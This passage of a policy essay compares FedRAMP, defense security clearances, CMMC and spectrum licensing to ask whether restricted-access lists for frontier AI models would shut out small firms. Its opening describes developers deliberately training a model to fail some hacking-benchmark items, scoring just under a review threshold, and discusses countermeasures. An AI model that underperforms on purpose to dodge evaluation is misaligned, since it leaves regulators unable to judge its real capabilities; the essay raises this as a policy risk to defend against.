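Published rules are easier to game. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might game benchmarks to get around regulation. For example, if officials reviewed any model that solved more than 60% of a published set of hacking problems, a developer could train its model to fail a few, score 59% and avoid review.

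Officials could reduce gaming by publishing the abilities they test and the threshold score while keeping the questions secret, as schools do with exams. They could also use several measures and act on the highest, as Toh and Jain suggest, so that a developer would have to fake all of them. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent gaming either, since large laboratories in regular contact with the agencies can probably estimate it.

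Applicants for early access can also game the criteria, and this is harder to solve. The evidence that is hardest to fake, such as thousands of hospital customers, is evidence that established firms have and new ones lack. Any firm, including a dishonest one, can write a security plan. The best compromise is probably to inspect how a firm stores the model's output, records use of the model and checks its staff. Inspections cost money, but a firm can pass one without having any customers.

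Another objection is that nobody can appeal against a secret test. This is largely true for reviews of models, since a developer can't dispute questions it has never seen. An outside assessor with a security clearance could repeat the test, though the developer would still have to trust the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists notes that its proposed research centers already have the secure facilities and technical staff needed.

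The objection is weaker for lists of users, because officials can explain why they doubt a security firm without revealing any hacking test. The exception is a refusal based on intelligence, such as evidence that a foreign military secretly owns the firm, which officials might be unable to explain without exposing a source. A judge or reviewer with a security clearance could examine that evidence on the firm's behalf, which is worse than a normal appeal but better than no appeal.

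Verification also excludes people who don't belong to an institution. Someone who finds software flaws at home may be as skilled as anyone at a large security firm but has no company records to check and no security team. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They say a broad middle tier, along with controlled access to the top tier for vetted researchers and auditors, would reduce this concentration but not eliminate it.

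An individual is harder to audit than a company and has less to lose in a lawsuit, though officials could check either one's identity just as easily. The limited version that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would give independent researchers is enough for much of their work. A researcher who needed the full model would again need a sponsor, either an approved firm to join or a university willing to vouch for them.

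## Does the cost of approval shut out small firms? FedRAMP and cloud services

A company that wants to sell a cloud service (software or computing power that customers use over the internet) to a US federal agency generally needs approval from FedRAMP. The White House budget office set up the program in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs it. A firm without approval can still sell to anyone else, but it loses access to most of the federal market.

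Firms pay most of the cost of FedRAMP approval before their first sale, so the program should show whether such costs keep small firms out. Since March 2025 officials have been trying to make approval cheaper and faster, which gives some evidence of what reform can do.

### The traditional route

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the traditional route in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). A provider goes through roughly six steps:

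1. It works out its impact level, which depends on how much harm a security failure would do. The levels are low, moderate and high, and the highest covers systems such as law enforcement and health. About three-quarters of the approvals that agencies were using in April 2023 were moderate.
2. It builds the standard security controls for that level into its product. Products designed for businesses often need re-engineering, such as new encryption.
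3. It finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it. It can first pay for an optional readiness report to show agencies that it is prepared.
4. It hires an independent assessor to test the controls, then writes a plan to fix any weaknesses.
5. The sponsoring agency reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's own office then checks the file and lists the service as approved.
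6. The provider keeps looking for weaknesses and reporting them, and assessors return periodically. FedRAMP calls this continuous monitoring.

Other agencies can then rely on the same file. Each still makes its own decision, but it doesn't have to repeat the assessment.

Providers could once apply to a joint board of three agencies instead of finding an agency sponsor. The board chose which applicants to review partly by how many agencies already used their services, which favored firms with federal customers. It closed before officials had built a replacement.

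### What approval costs

GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 cloud providers, three of them small businesses. Eight providers, including all three small ones, estimated what they had spent on approval between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million.

These figures are rough because the providers counted different things. Four left out labor and contractors, so the lowest figures are probably too low. One provider reported about $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business that also counted labor and new infrastructure reported $3 million. GAO also drew its sample from services that had won approval, so it could not measure how many firms gave up or never applied, the number that matters most in judging a barrier to entry.

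Sponsoring agencies also pay, and their estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs spent an average of about $380,000 on each of 27 services. Because other agencies can reuse a sponsor's work, each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. Four providers, two of them small, told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, in some cases because agencies wanted the product but did not want to pay to sponsor it.

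An agency that plans to spend $200,000 a year on a small firm's software may be unwilling to spend $380,000 to sponsor it, but the same expense hardly matters on a $20 million contract. A sponsor requirement can therefore give large sellers an advantage even when officials don't favor them. Defense contractors also need a sponsor to get security clearances.

Delay made this worse. In a September 2025 review of its own record, FedRAMP (2025) said that a year earlier it had been "a program operating in crisis." Final reviews were taking more than a year, and a newcomer that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had complained that approval for a significant change to an existing product took another 4 to 12 months.

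FedRAMP also admitted that its requirements had pushed companies to build separate government versions of their services, which were "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive" than the commercial ones. High prices and slow innovation are signs of entrenchment, but the cost of building separate versions could explain both even if no firm had market power.

### When approval pays for itself

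A firm should apply only if it expects its profit on federal sales to exceed the cost of approval and upkeep. If S is yearly federal sales, m is the profit margin before approval costs, C is the cost of approval, U is yearly upkeep and T is the number of years the product will sell, the condition is:

T × m × S > C + T × U

The two values of C come from GAO's range, and the other figures here are invented. If the product sells for five years at a 40% margin, and yearly upkeep costs 20% of the original approval cost, the condition simplifies to S > C. A firm therefore breaks even when its yearly federal sales equal the cost of approval.

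The table compares a small firm with total revenue of $10 million a year and a large one with $10 billion. It shows each firm's gain over five years after paying for approval and upkeep.

| | Expected federal sales per year | Gain if approval costs $300,000 | Gain if approval costs $3.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | $1 million | $1.4 million | −$5.4 million |
| Large firm | $50 million | $99.4 million | $92.6 million |

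The large firm should apply whether the cost falls at the low end or the high end. The small firm should apply only if the cost is at the low end, because at the high end it would need federal sales equal to 37% of its current revenue. Its decision therefore depends on a cost that the providers GAO studied could barely estimate even afterward.

If approval takes two of the product's five years, the firm has only three years of sales to recover its money. The break-even point then rises by a third, to $400,000 a year at the low end and about $4.9 million at the high end.

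The same example also supports FedRAMP's defenders. Suppose the small firm's $1 million comes from five agencies that pay $200,000 each, and each agency brings in $400,000 in profit over five years, before approval costs. If every agency required its own $300,000 approval, the firm would spend $600,000 per customer, including upkeep. It would lose money on each one, so it would stay out of the market. With a shared approval, it spends the $600,000 once and makes a profit once it has two customers.

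GSA calls this principle "do once, use many times", and agencies do apply it. According to GAO, the 24 largest agencies were using 390 approvals in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. There were 300 approved services by then, so each averaged about five of these agencies as users. Five is more than enough for the small firm if approval costs $300,000, but it would need 19 if approval costs $3.7 million.

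Reusing an approval across agencies helps firms of any size, but it helps most those with enough salespeople to visit many agencies. Small providers told FedRAMP (2018) that approval took a larger share of their resources but put them on a more equal footing when agencies required it from all bidders.

### Who gets through

The number of approved services has grown much faster since late 2024.

| Date | Approved services |
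|---|---|
| April 2023 | 300 |
| October 2024 | Slightly more than 350 |
| Spring 2026 | 502 |
| November 2026 | 557 |

The spring figure comes from MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, and the latest figure comes from FedRAMP's home page. FedRAMP took 13 years to complete its first 350 or so approvals, or about 27 a year. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it completed 144, of which 131 used the traditional route.

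Much of that surge came from clearing a backlog. Nearly 90 services were already waiting when the year began, and without them the total would have been about 54, no better than the year before, since GSA (2025) reported that 114 approvals were more than double the previous year's number.

Applications, a better measure of entry, also rose. In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported 69 finished applications in ten months, compared with 67 in its previous best full year, and 45 readiness reports, compared with 31. The traditional requirements had changed little by then, but final reviews were much faster. This suggests that waiting, as well as cost, had deterred firms, although demand for AI services may also have brought in new applicants.

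The faster reviews involved a tradeoff, because FedRAMP's board let reviewers focus on giving agencies enough information to judge risks instead of trying to eliminate them, as they had before. If this made federal data less safe, the effects might take years to appear.

There is little evidence on the size of approved firms. In 2018 FedRAMP reported that over 30% of its providers were small businesses, a category that included firms with sales of up to $35.5 million. Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026) estimated that federal cloud spending with small businesses rose from $3.8 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2025. Small firms do best in software, which is cheaper to offer than raw computing power, but the licenses tend to be short and agencies can easily switch. Deltek's totals may include spending on small contractors that work with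 other companies' cloud products, so they don't measure how many small firms won approval of their own.

In November 2026, FedRAMP's home page listed about 70 services added in the previous 30 days. Some belonged to large companies such as Microsoft and Thomson Reuters, but many were little known, such as ChemIllusion and KineticCode. The number of approved services had grown by only 55 since spring, so most of the 70 were probably just starting the approval process.

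Business looks more concentrated among some of the middlemen than among the cloud providers. Coalfire, one of the independent assessors, was associated with 5,950 of 11,738 recorded uses of approved services, or 50.7%, according to one of its executives (Shnider, 2026, *RAMPCon Insights*). Vendors working with Carahsoft, a government software reseller, account for more than half of approved services, according to a company announcement (*Carahsoft Partners Achieve Significant FedRAMP Milestones in 2025*, National Law Review). Neither figure shows which cloud providers have the most agency customers. That became harder to find out in July 2026, when FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse counts.

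Nine agencies told the budget office that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP approval in early fiscal year 2023. Officials told GAO that one reason was that some services were already in use before FedRAMP existed. Providers of those services had an advantage that a newcomer could not get, which is a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of a product's security with Key Security Indicators, specific outcomes that a provider demonstrates largely through automated checks. FedRAMP also renamed its approvals "certifications" and its levels "classes". Class B corresponds to the old low level, Class C to moderate and Class D to high. Class A is new and meant for providers new to FedRAMP.

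A provider can now apply for Classes A to C directly to FedRAMP's office, without a sponsoring agency. The traditional route still mostly requires a sponsor, though in August 2026 FedRAMP (2026) opened two temporary exceptions, one for companies whose sponsor had dropped out. Companies that want to handle the most sensitive data must wait for 20x, which officials expected to pilot for Class D in late 2026 and offer formally in early 2027.

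The biggest change for a small firm may be Class A, which accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial security audit that many software companies already buy for their business customers. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. The firm in the break-even example could therefore list its product and pay for the full assessment only once it had some sales.

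The higher classes still have demanding requirements. According to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), a Class C provider must repeatedly check each indicator with at least two automated methods and, from January 2027, have an independent assessor review every indicator at least once a year. These requirements suit a new company with modern software better than an old one with manual procedures, but meeting them costs money every year. FedRAMP asked for comments in January 2026 on a proposal for reporting assessment costs. Without such figures, it is hard to tell how far 20x has moved the break-even point.

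Few firms have been certified under FedRAMP 20x so far. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported seven Class A certifications in early November and one Class C under the final rules, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. About two dozen more services held certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 products had started the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. FedRAMP's home page gave a total of 37 services certified under 20x, less than 7% of all approved services.

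The pilots were also unrepresentative. The first produced 12 early approvals from 26 applications. The second accepted only firms that had passed the first, prioritized AI services, and a few urgent categories such as compliance tools, according to FedRAMP (2026). Several participants, including Vanta, Paramify and Secureframe, sell compliance software, so they had the skills and a marketing reason to go first. The permanent route had been open for only about three months when Will wrote. The nearly 100 products in the queue will be better evidence.

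Small firms may also gain approval with help from a more experienced company. Presage, which makes software that measures vital signs without contact, finished the process in 62 days after partnering with Knox Systems, according to *Presage, Knox Gain FedRAMP Authorization for Vital Sign Tech* (Jamison, 2026). Other firms run their product inside a system that already has approval. This can greatly reduce the cost of entry, but the host can charge for access to the government market.

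### The priority lane for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP created a faster lane for AI services, after recommendations from its board and from the council of agencies' chief information officers. It covers chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) published five conditions:

- business features such as single sign-on
- a guarantee that training on a customer's data won't carry information out of that customer's environment without permission
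- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council
- a place on GSA's list of approved suppliers
- the ability to meet 20x requirements within two months

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first product on the priority list in September 2025, with a recommendation from the council and demand from more than five agencies. By November, Google's Gemini for Government and Perplexity's platform also had 20x certifications, but it is unclear whether they used the lane. ExecutiveGov reported that FedRAMP planned to finalize the first three approvals from the lane in 2026.

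Unlike the data protection condition, which concerns security, the demand condition measures popularity. A start-up with a safer chatbot but no federal customers could meet it only by persuading the council, or five large agencies, to request a product they could not yet use freely. The old joint board used a similar test. Prioritizing popular services makes sense when reviewers are scarce, because each review benefits more employees, but firms that are already ahead get reviewed first. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reported that the council was also drawing up a wider list of priority services.

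Still, the lane didn't keep other companies out of the market after OpenAI entered. The conditions were public, and the ordinary 20x route opened to firms without a sponsor a year later. Perplexity, a much younger company than Google, was the first to complete Class C under the final rules. The lane gave some companies a months-long head start, which matters if agencies seldom change chatbots once their staff have learned to use one.

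### How far the lesson carries to AI models

FedRAMP's record suggests that a costly approval process deters some small firms without shutting them all out, and that waiting and the need for a sponsor can do as much harm as the cost. A security firm could also apply the break-even test to an AI tier, weighing the cost of qualifying against the extra sales from the restricted model. But the firm would need to know what qualifying involves, and the White House has not published its conditions.

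An AI list could do more damage to small firms than FedRAMP, even if approval cost the same. A cloud company without FedRAMP approval can build its business on commercial customers and apply later. A security firm without access to a restricted model may lose its commercial customers to an approved rival and never earn enough to apply. Delays could also hurt more. FedRAMP's goal of reviewing a finished application within 30 days would be a great improvement for cloud companies, but 30 days is slow for AI models that developers replace every few months.

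Officials have a security reason to keep a list of approved AI users short that mostly doesn't apply to FedRAMP. Each additional user of a dangerous model is another possible source of leaks, whereas FedRAMP checks whether a product protects its customers' data, and approving one more product does little to endanger the users of the others. FedRAMP's plan to certify thousands of services therefore doesn't show that an AI list could safely grow as long.

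Reuse of approvals might carry over better. A security firm that wants restricted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have to satisfy each company separately. If all three accepted one vetting, the firm would pay once, like the cloud company with five agencies. But one mistaken refusal would then shut the firm out of all three models.

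## Does needing a sponsor shut out new firms? Security clearances in defense contracting

FedRAMP has begun to let cloud companies apply without a sponsor, but a company that wants to do classified work for the US government still needs one. The work requires two kinds of approval. A personnel clearance allows one person to see secrets up to a given level, usually Secret or Top Secret. A facility clearance applies to the company, not to a building. Until the company has one, its employees can't see classified material for its contracts, even if they have personnel clearances.

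*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, sets the conditions a company must meet to get a clearance. The company must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Any foreign ownership or influence must be too weak to conflict with the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the person who watches for insider threats must all hold personnel clearances. The company must also need the access for a genuine government purpose. It cannot apply on its own, so a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it.

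*Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, says that whether a company should have a clearance is "a government question, not a business one", because it depends on whether the government needs the company to see its secrets. Requiring a sponsor also has a practical purpose. The government pays for the background investigations, so if anyone could apply, companies could use up investigators' time on clearances they might never need.

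### The sponsor circle

Needing a sponsor does not completely shut out new firms, even though a company needs a clearance to do classified work and classified work to justify a clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *How companies get facility clearance*, a company without a clearance can bid for and win a classified contract if it is eligible for one, and the agency then sponsors it. The federal rule also allows sponsorship while companies are still competing, which matters when bidders have to read classified requirements.

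Time is a bigger obstacle. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of these cases, publishes no processing time for facility clearances. In *The process for a cleared company to sponsor a Facility Clearance*, the security contractor Adamo Security estimates that a facility clearance typically takes three to eight months from the sponsor's letter, and says it has seen cases take more than a year. The sponsored firm's employees then need personal clearances. ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's latest average times, in days, for contractors' employees seeking their first clearance.

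| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Other official figures are much lower. The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gave 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret in early 2026. But those figures covered only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait, and left out the slowest tenth of cases. If nine cases take 50 days each and the tenth takes 600, the fastest 90% average 50 days while the true average is 105. DCSA has now switched to the overall average, so comparing its latest figures with earlier ones can't show whether waits have grown. GAO also found errors in the statistics for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, some caused by a DCSA miscalculation.

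It is unclear how much the company's wait overlaps with its employees' waits. Under the federal rule, DCSA will process employees named during bidding at the same time as the company. Adamo Security says a company cannot seek clearances for its other employees until its managers have theirs. Adamo's estimate and the average time for a Secret clearance imply that a new company would wait about 6.5 to 8 months if the two processes ran together, or 9.5 to 14.5 months if one followed the other. DCSA can shorten the wait by granting a temporary clearance at its sole discretion.

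An agency that wants the work to start soon therefore has a good reason to choose a bidder that already has a clearance. The wait also costs the newcomer money. If it hires ten engineers at $15,000 a month each and can't find them other work, it pays $975,000 over six and a half months before they can start.

DCSA may also end a company's clearance when the company no longer needs access, which Adamo says can happen as soon as a contract finishes. A small company with one classified contract may then have to repeat the clearance process for its next one, while a large contractor with dozens of overlapping contracts does not.

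### Ways in, and what they cost

A newcomer without a clearance cannot win the main contract and hire a cleared company for the classified part. A prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, must have a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if only the subcontractors will see anything classified.

The newcomer can instead become a subcontractor, with the prime contractor as its sponsor. The prime contractor then decides whether the newcomer can enter the market, deals with the customer, and may learn a lot about the newcomer's technology. It gains by sponsoring a company that makes a part it needs but loses by sponsoring one that could replace it, so the sponsorship system is likely to admit more specialist suppliers than direct rivals.

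The companies can also form a joint venture. The venture must be a separate legal entity with its own security officials, and it needs either a classified contract or a sponsor. The established partner shares the profits, and under a federal mentoring program it can compete through the venture for contracts reserved for small firms. The newcomer gets experience on a classified contract, which it can cite in later bids.

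Sharing a secure building solves only the narrower problem of where to do classified work. Clearing a company and approving it to store classified material are separate government decisions, so a company can be cleared without owning a secure room. Its staff can work at an agency's site or a prime contractor's, and some landlords now rent out shared secure offices. But a company that depends on a prime contractor's rooms needs that contractor's goodwill. Large corporate groups have an easier option, because the rule lets a parent and subsidiary at the same location share security services if DCSA approves.

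### Why there are fewer defense contractors

The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense has fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The remaining five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The report takes this count from a commission that published it in 2002, so most of the decline had happened by then. The report's own figures for ten types of weapon show the same pattern.

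| US suppliers of | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten types added together | 62 | 31 | 25 |

The last row counts a company once for each type of weapon it supplies. Of the 37 places lost, 31 were gone by 1998. Defense companies needed clearances throughout the Cold War, so the clearance requirement can't explain why half the places disappeared in eight years.

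The report offers better explanations. Companies merge more when defense budgets shrink. Mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year in lean periods, but $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the 2001 attacks. Low interest rates also make acquisitions cheaper. Major weapons programs take so long that a company that loses one competition may be unable to keep its engineers until the next. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, also cites start-up costs, which can reach billions of dollars for a submarine yard, and the expertise needed to deal with the defense bureaucracy.

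Clearances could still help explain why so few newcomers replaced the lost suppliers. None of the ten types had more suppliers in 2020 than in 1998. But the count leaves out some new firms. It lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin for expendable rockets, although SpaceX was already launching military satellites on partly reusable rockets.

About half of the Defense Department's contract spending attracts at least two bidders. For weapons and other major equipment the share is only 15% to 40%, while food service and grounds maintenance attract many bidders. This pattern is consistent with clearances deterring entry, because weapons work more often involves secrets. But high development costs, or the original maker's control of the designs needed for spare parts and upgrades, could produce the same pattern even if clearances had no effect.

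GAO reported in 2021 that the number of small businesses winning defense contracts fell by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, while the money they received rose by about 15%. The average small supplier therefore received about twice as much in 2020 as in 2011. If the Defense Department had combined its purchases into fewer, larger contracts, the figures would look much the same even if clearances were quick, so they don't show that clearances caused the decline.

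No study appears to have isolated the effect of clearances on entry. Waiting times have varied a lot over the past decade, so researchers could compare similar companies that happened to apply in fast and slow years. They would need records of companies that gave up, which the government may not keep. The harm from the consolidation is also uncertain. The department reports that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices, but it warns of weaker innovation and fragile supply chains.

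### What happened when the Air Force asked for ideas

The best evidence on new defense companies concerns a different obstacle, which is how the military describes what it wants. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which reserves research money for small companies. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specifies a product, such as a lighter battery for a particular radio, and companies compete to develop it. In an open competition, companies suggest what the Air Force might find useful. The Air Force ran both at the same time, so changes in its budget or priorities can't explain the difference in results.

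Companies that win research awards usually do better afterward than those that lose, but they may have been better to begin with. Howell and colleagues therefore compared companies just above the funding cutoff with companies just below it, which should be much alike. In simplified form, they estimated:

Y = c + τW + f(s)

Y is a later outcome, such as whether the company wins a defense contract. W is 1 if the company won the award and 0 if it didn't, and s is the distance between its score and the cutoff. f(s) accounts for the fact that companies with higher scores tend to do better anyway. Each competition has its own constant, c, so the method compares a company only with rivals for the same award. τ is the effect of winning. In an invented example, if 8% of companies just below the cutoff and 14% of those just above it later won a defense contract, τ would be 6 percentage points.

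The working-paper version of *Opening up Military Innovation* found that winning an open award made companies more likely to get defense contracts outside the research program, a sign that the military was adopting their technology. Winners also attracted more venture capital and filed more patents. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology. Their winners became more dependent on the program and went on to win more conventional awards, so a program reserved for small companies developed its own incumbents.

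Open competitions may have worked partly because they drew different companies, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself mattered. Their study provides less evidence about clearances, because it didn't compare companies with and without them and early research of this kind is mostly unclassified. It also measures effects only for companies near the cutoff. Still, winners of the open competitions later obtained ordinary defense contracts, so either they got the clearances they needed or there was enough unclassified work for them. For at least some small companies, clearances were not the main barrier.

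### CMMC, a new approval for unclassified work

The Defense Department has recently tried to add its own approval for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information. These contractors have had to follow a federal cybersecurity standard since 2017, but the department mostly took their word that they did. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

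The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and revised in 2024. Level 1 requires basic precautions and was supposed to be enough for most small businesses. Level 2 applies the full standard to companies that handle the sensitive information, and Level 3 adds controls for high-priority programs. The department planned to introduce the checks in four phases.

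| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 10, 2025 | Contractors assess themselves | In force |
| II | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessors check many Level 2 companies | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government-led reviews begin for Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | The rules cover all relevant contracts | Suspended |

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended everything after Phase I and announced a 60-day review, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. It had estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. That estimate assumed the company already met the standard. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) put the total cost at up to $593,800 for a small company that needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that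 could assess itself.

If SBA's two figures describe similar companies, suspending outside checks saves an honest company about 35% of the cost. A company that reports security it doesn't have saves far more.

Certificates generally last three years. At a 10% profit margin, a company would need about $2 million a year in defense sales to recover $593,800 before its certificate expires, though some of the equipment would last longer. A company seeking its first defense contract has to spend the money before it can compete. An established contractor may already have a compliant network and can recover some of its costs through the contracts it holds. CSIS calls this an "asymmetric advantage" for incumbents.

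Prime contractors made the problem worse by demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that didn't handle sensitive information, in case they handled it later. Assessors were also scarce. SBA said there were only about 100 approved assessors for the more than 120,000 small businesses that would have had to seek compliance, or about 1,200 businesses per assessor, though many of those businesses could have assessed themselves. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage. Waivers were possible, but GAO warned that relying on them could undermine the program.

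There is little solid evidence that companies have left defense work. SBA says the pressure caused "many firms to leave or consider leaving," which combines companies that left with companies that only thought about it. The Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) said that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out, but it relied partly on SBA's reports. Neither agency gave a count. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that the department's review received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favor of the pause and some reform. Companies that found the rules burdensome were probably the most likely to respond.

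By late October, the task force in charge of the review had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). CSIS expects some version of the program to return and suggests ten-year loans or grants for the initial costs. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programs that can cover CMMC compliance. Unlike an exemption for small companies, such aid would lower the barrier for newcomers without weakening the standard.

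### The security reply

Clearances are meant to keep secrets from foreign governments, from companies those governments control, and from employees who might sell or leak them. A small supplier can hold the design of a critical part or connect to a larger contractor's network, so thieves have reason to target it despite its size. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes loosening CMMC for now. The assessors also ask how the department will prove that contractors follow the rules. They would profit from more assessments, but the inspector general's finding of ten failures out of ten supports their concern.

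Approval doesn't guarantee security either. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013, worked for a contractor and held a clearance. Kirsten Davies, the department's current chief information officer, told a conference that CMMC checked a company only at one point in time and did nothing to protect the machinery on its production lines.

The security argument is strong for most of the conditions in the clearance rule, such as the limits on foreign ownership, but weaker for the sponsor requirement. A clearance alone doesn't give its holder access to secrets, because the holder also needs a specific reason to see each one. Officials could investigate a company without a sponsor and give it no access until it won a contract. The main drawback would be more work for investigators, whose time is already scarce. DCSA continuously monitors about 984,000 people in industry,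 and its workload of new cases has been rising since February 2026.

### Getting onto an AI list through a sponsor

A security firm that wants early access to a restricted AI model may also need a sponsor. Executive Order 14409 creates no way to apply, so a newcomer may have to persuade a laboratory or an agency to suggest its name. Defense companies, by contrast, can read the rule on who may sponsor them.

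The choice of sponsor matters as much as the requirement to have one. An agency that sponsors a defense company usually wants to buy from it, so the agency gains if the company is cleared. An AI laboratory that sponsors a firm gains a customer, but it may prefer a large one, or one that doesn't compete with its existing partners. A rival that already has approval has the least reason to sponsor a new firm. If officials want to keep the sponsor requirement, they could let a hospital or a power company sponsor the firm it wants to hire. That would also reproduce the most useful feature of the clearance system, which lets a company win work before it is approved.

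Clearance rules also limit how much a company can profit from its status. A contractor may not use its facility clearance in advertising, except to recruit cleared staff. CrowdStrike, by contrast, uses its early access to AI models as a selling point. Banning trusted partners from advertising their status would cost little and would not affect security, though early access could still make their products better.

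The clearance system would be too slow for AI. An average Secret clearance takes more than twice as long as OpenAI took to replace GPT-5.6-Cyber. Officials could vet firms before they needed a model, but they would have to separate vetting from access, and they would vet some firms that never used a model. Approval for a restricted model normally comes with access to it, so a test of need makes more sense for an AI list than for a clearance.

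## Do license holders use scarce rights against rivals? Spectrum licensing

The US government can clear any number of companies to see classified information, but it can't let them all transmit on the same radio frequency in the same place, because their signals would interfere. Preventing this interference is the main reason governments license radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and mobile data. Westling (2026), in *The Invisible Infrastructure*, writes that scarcity also depends on how companies design their networks and on the legal rights that set who may transmit, where and under what conditions.

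A spectrum license gives its holder something that a rival can't have at the same time. If companies ever use official permission against competitors, we would expect them to do so with spectrum licenses.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

The United States has assigned frequencies in four ways, which Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, dates as follows.

| Period | Method | Who got the license |
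|---|---|---|
| 1912–1927 | First come, first served | Whoever was already using the frequency |
| 1927–1984 | Hearings | The applicant that officials thought would best serve the "public interest" |
| 1984–1994 | Lotteries for most licenses, hearings for broadcasting | A random qualified applicant |
| From 1994 | Auctions for most licenses, hearings for broadcasting | The highest bidder |

In hearings, officials gave licenses away in return for promises to serve the public. Hazlett calls hearings wasteful and politically charged, since officials had wide freedom to choose between applicants. Of the four methods, hearings most resemble how officials help choose trusted partners for AI models. But applicants for a radio license at least knew about the contest and could enter it.

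Lotteries took the politics out of the choice but wasted money in another way. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, received nearly 400,000 applications for more than 1,400 cellular phone licenses. Entrants had to show that they could build and run a phone network, so "application mills" sprang up to produce the paperwork. If a license is worth $10 million and 300 people enter the draw, each can spend up to about $33,000 on an application and still expect to break even. If they all spend that much, they use up the whole value of the license. Hazlett estimates the actual waste at $500 million to $1 billion.

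Economists had been recommending auctions for decades. Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed them in 1951, and Ronald Coase made the best-known case for them in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). In a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes, he asked why a commission rather than "the ordinary pricing mechanism" should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a broadcaster. An official would struggle to compare such different uses, but each user has some idea of what the frequency is worth to it.

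New Zealand was the first country to hold spectrum auctions, in 1989, according to Hazlett and Munoz (2010). The U.S. Congress authorized them in 1993, and the first American auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide licenses for $617 million in five days. By April 1996, American auctions had raised over $20 billion.

### Who gained from the 1927 act?

Congress resisted spectrum auctions for a long time despite their apparent advantages. Coase thought this was a mistake, but Hazlett thinks the old system served the people who designed it, as they intended.

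In Hazlett's account, the first-come rule had worked well until the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in July 1926. Stations then interfered with one another, and demand for regulation grew. According to a history published by the Cato Institute, politicians led by Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, wanted more power over who broadcast and what they said. Owners of large commercial stations wanted barriers to entry and supplied the phrase "public interest" for the Radio Act of 1927. Established stations got free licenses and protection from newcomers, and the politicians got influence over programs.

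This fits Stigler's theory that industries often seek regulation, but the evidence is not conclusive. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, points out that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 act in 1934, after seeing its results for seven years. An innocent mistake therefore seems unlikely. But lawmakers might also have kept the hearings because they sincerely believed they served the public. More than forty years after Coase wrote, Moss and Fein (2003) revisited the dispute between his explanation and Hazlett's in *Radio Regulation Revisited*.

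### Why an incumbent can outbid a better user

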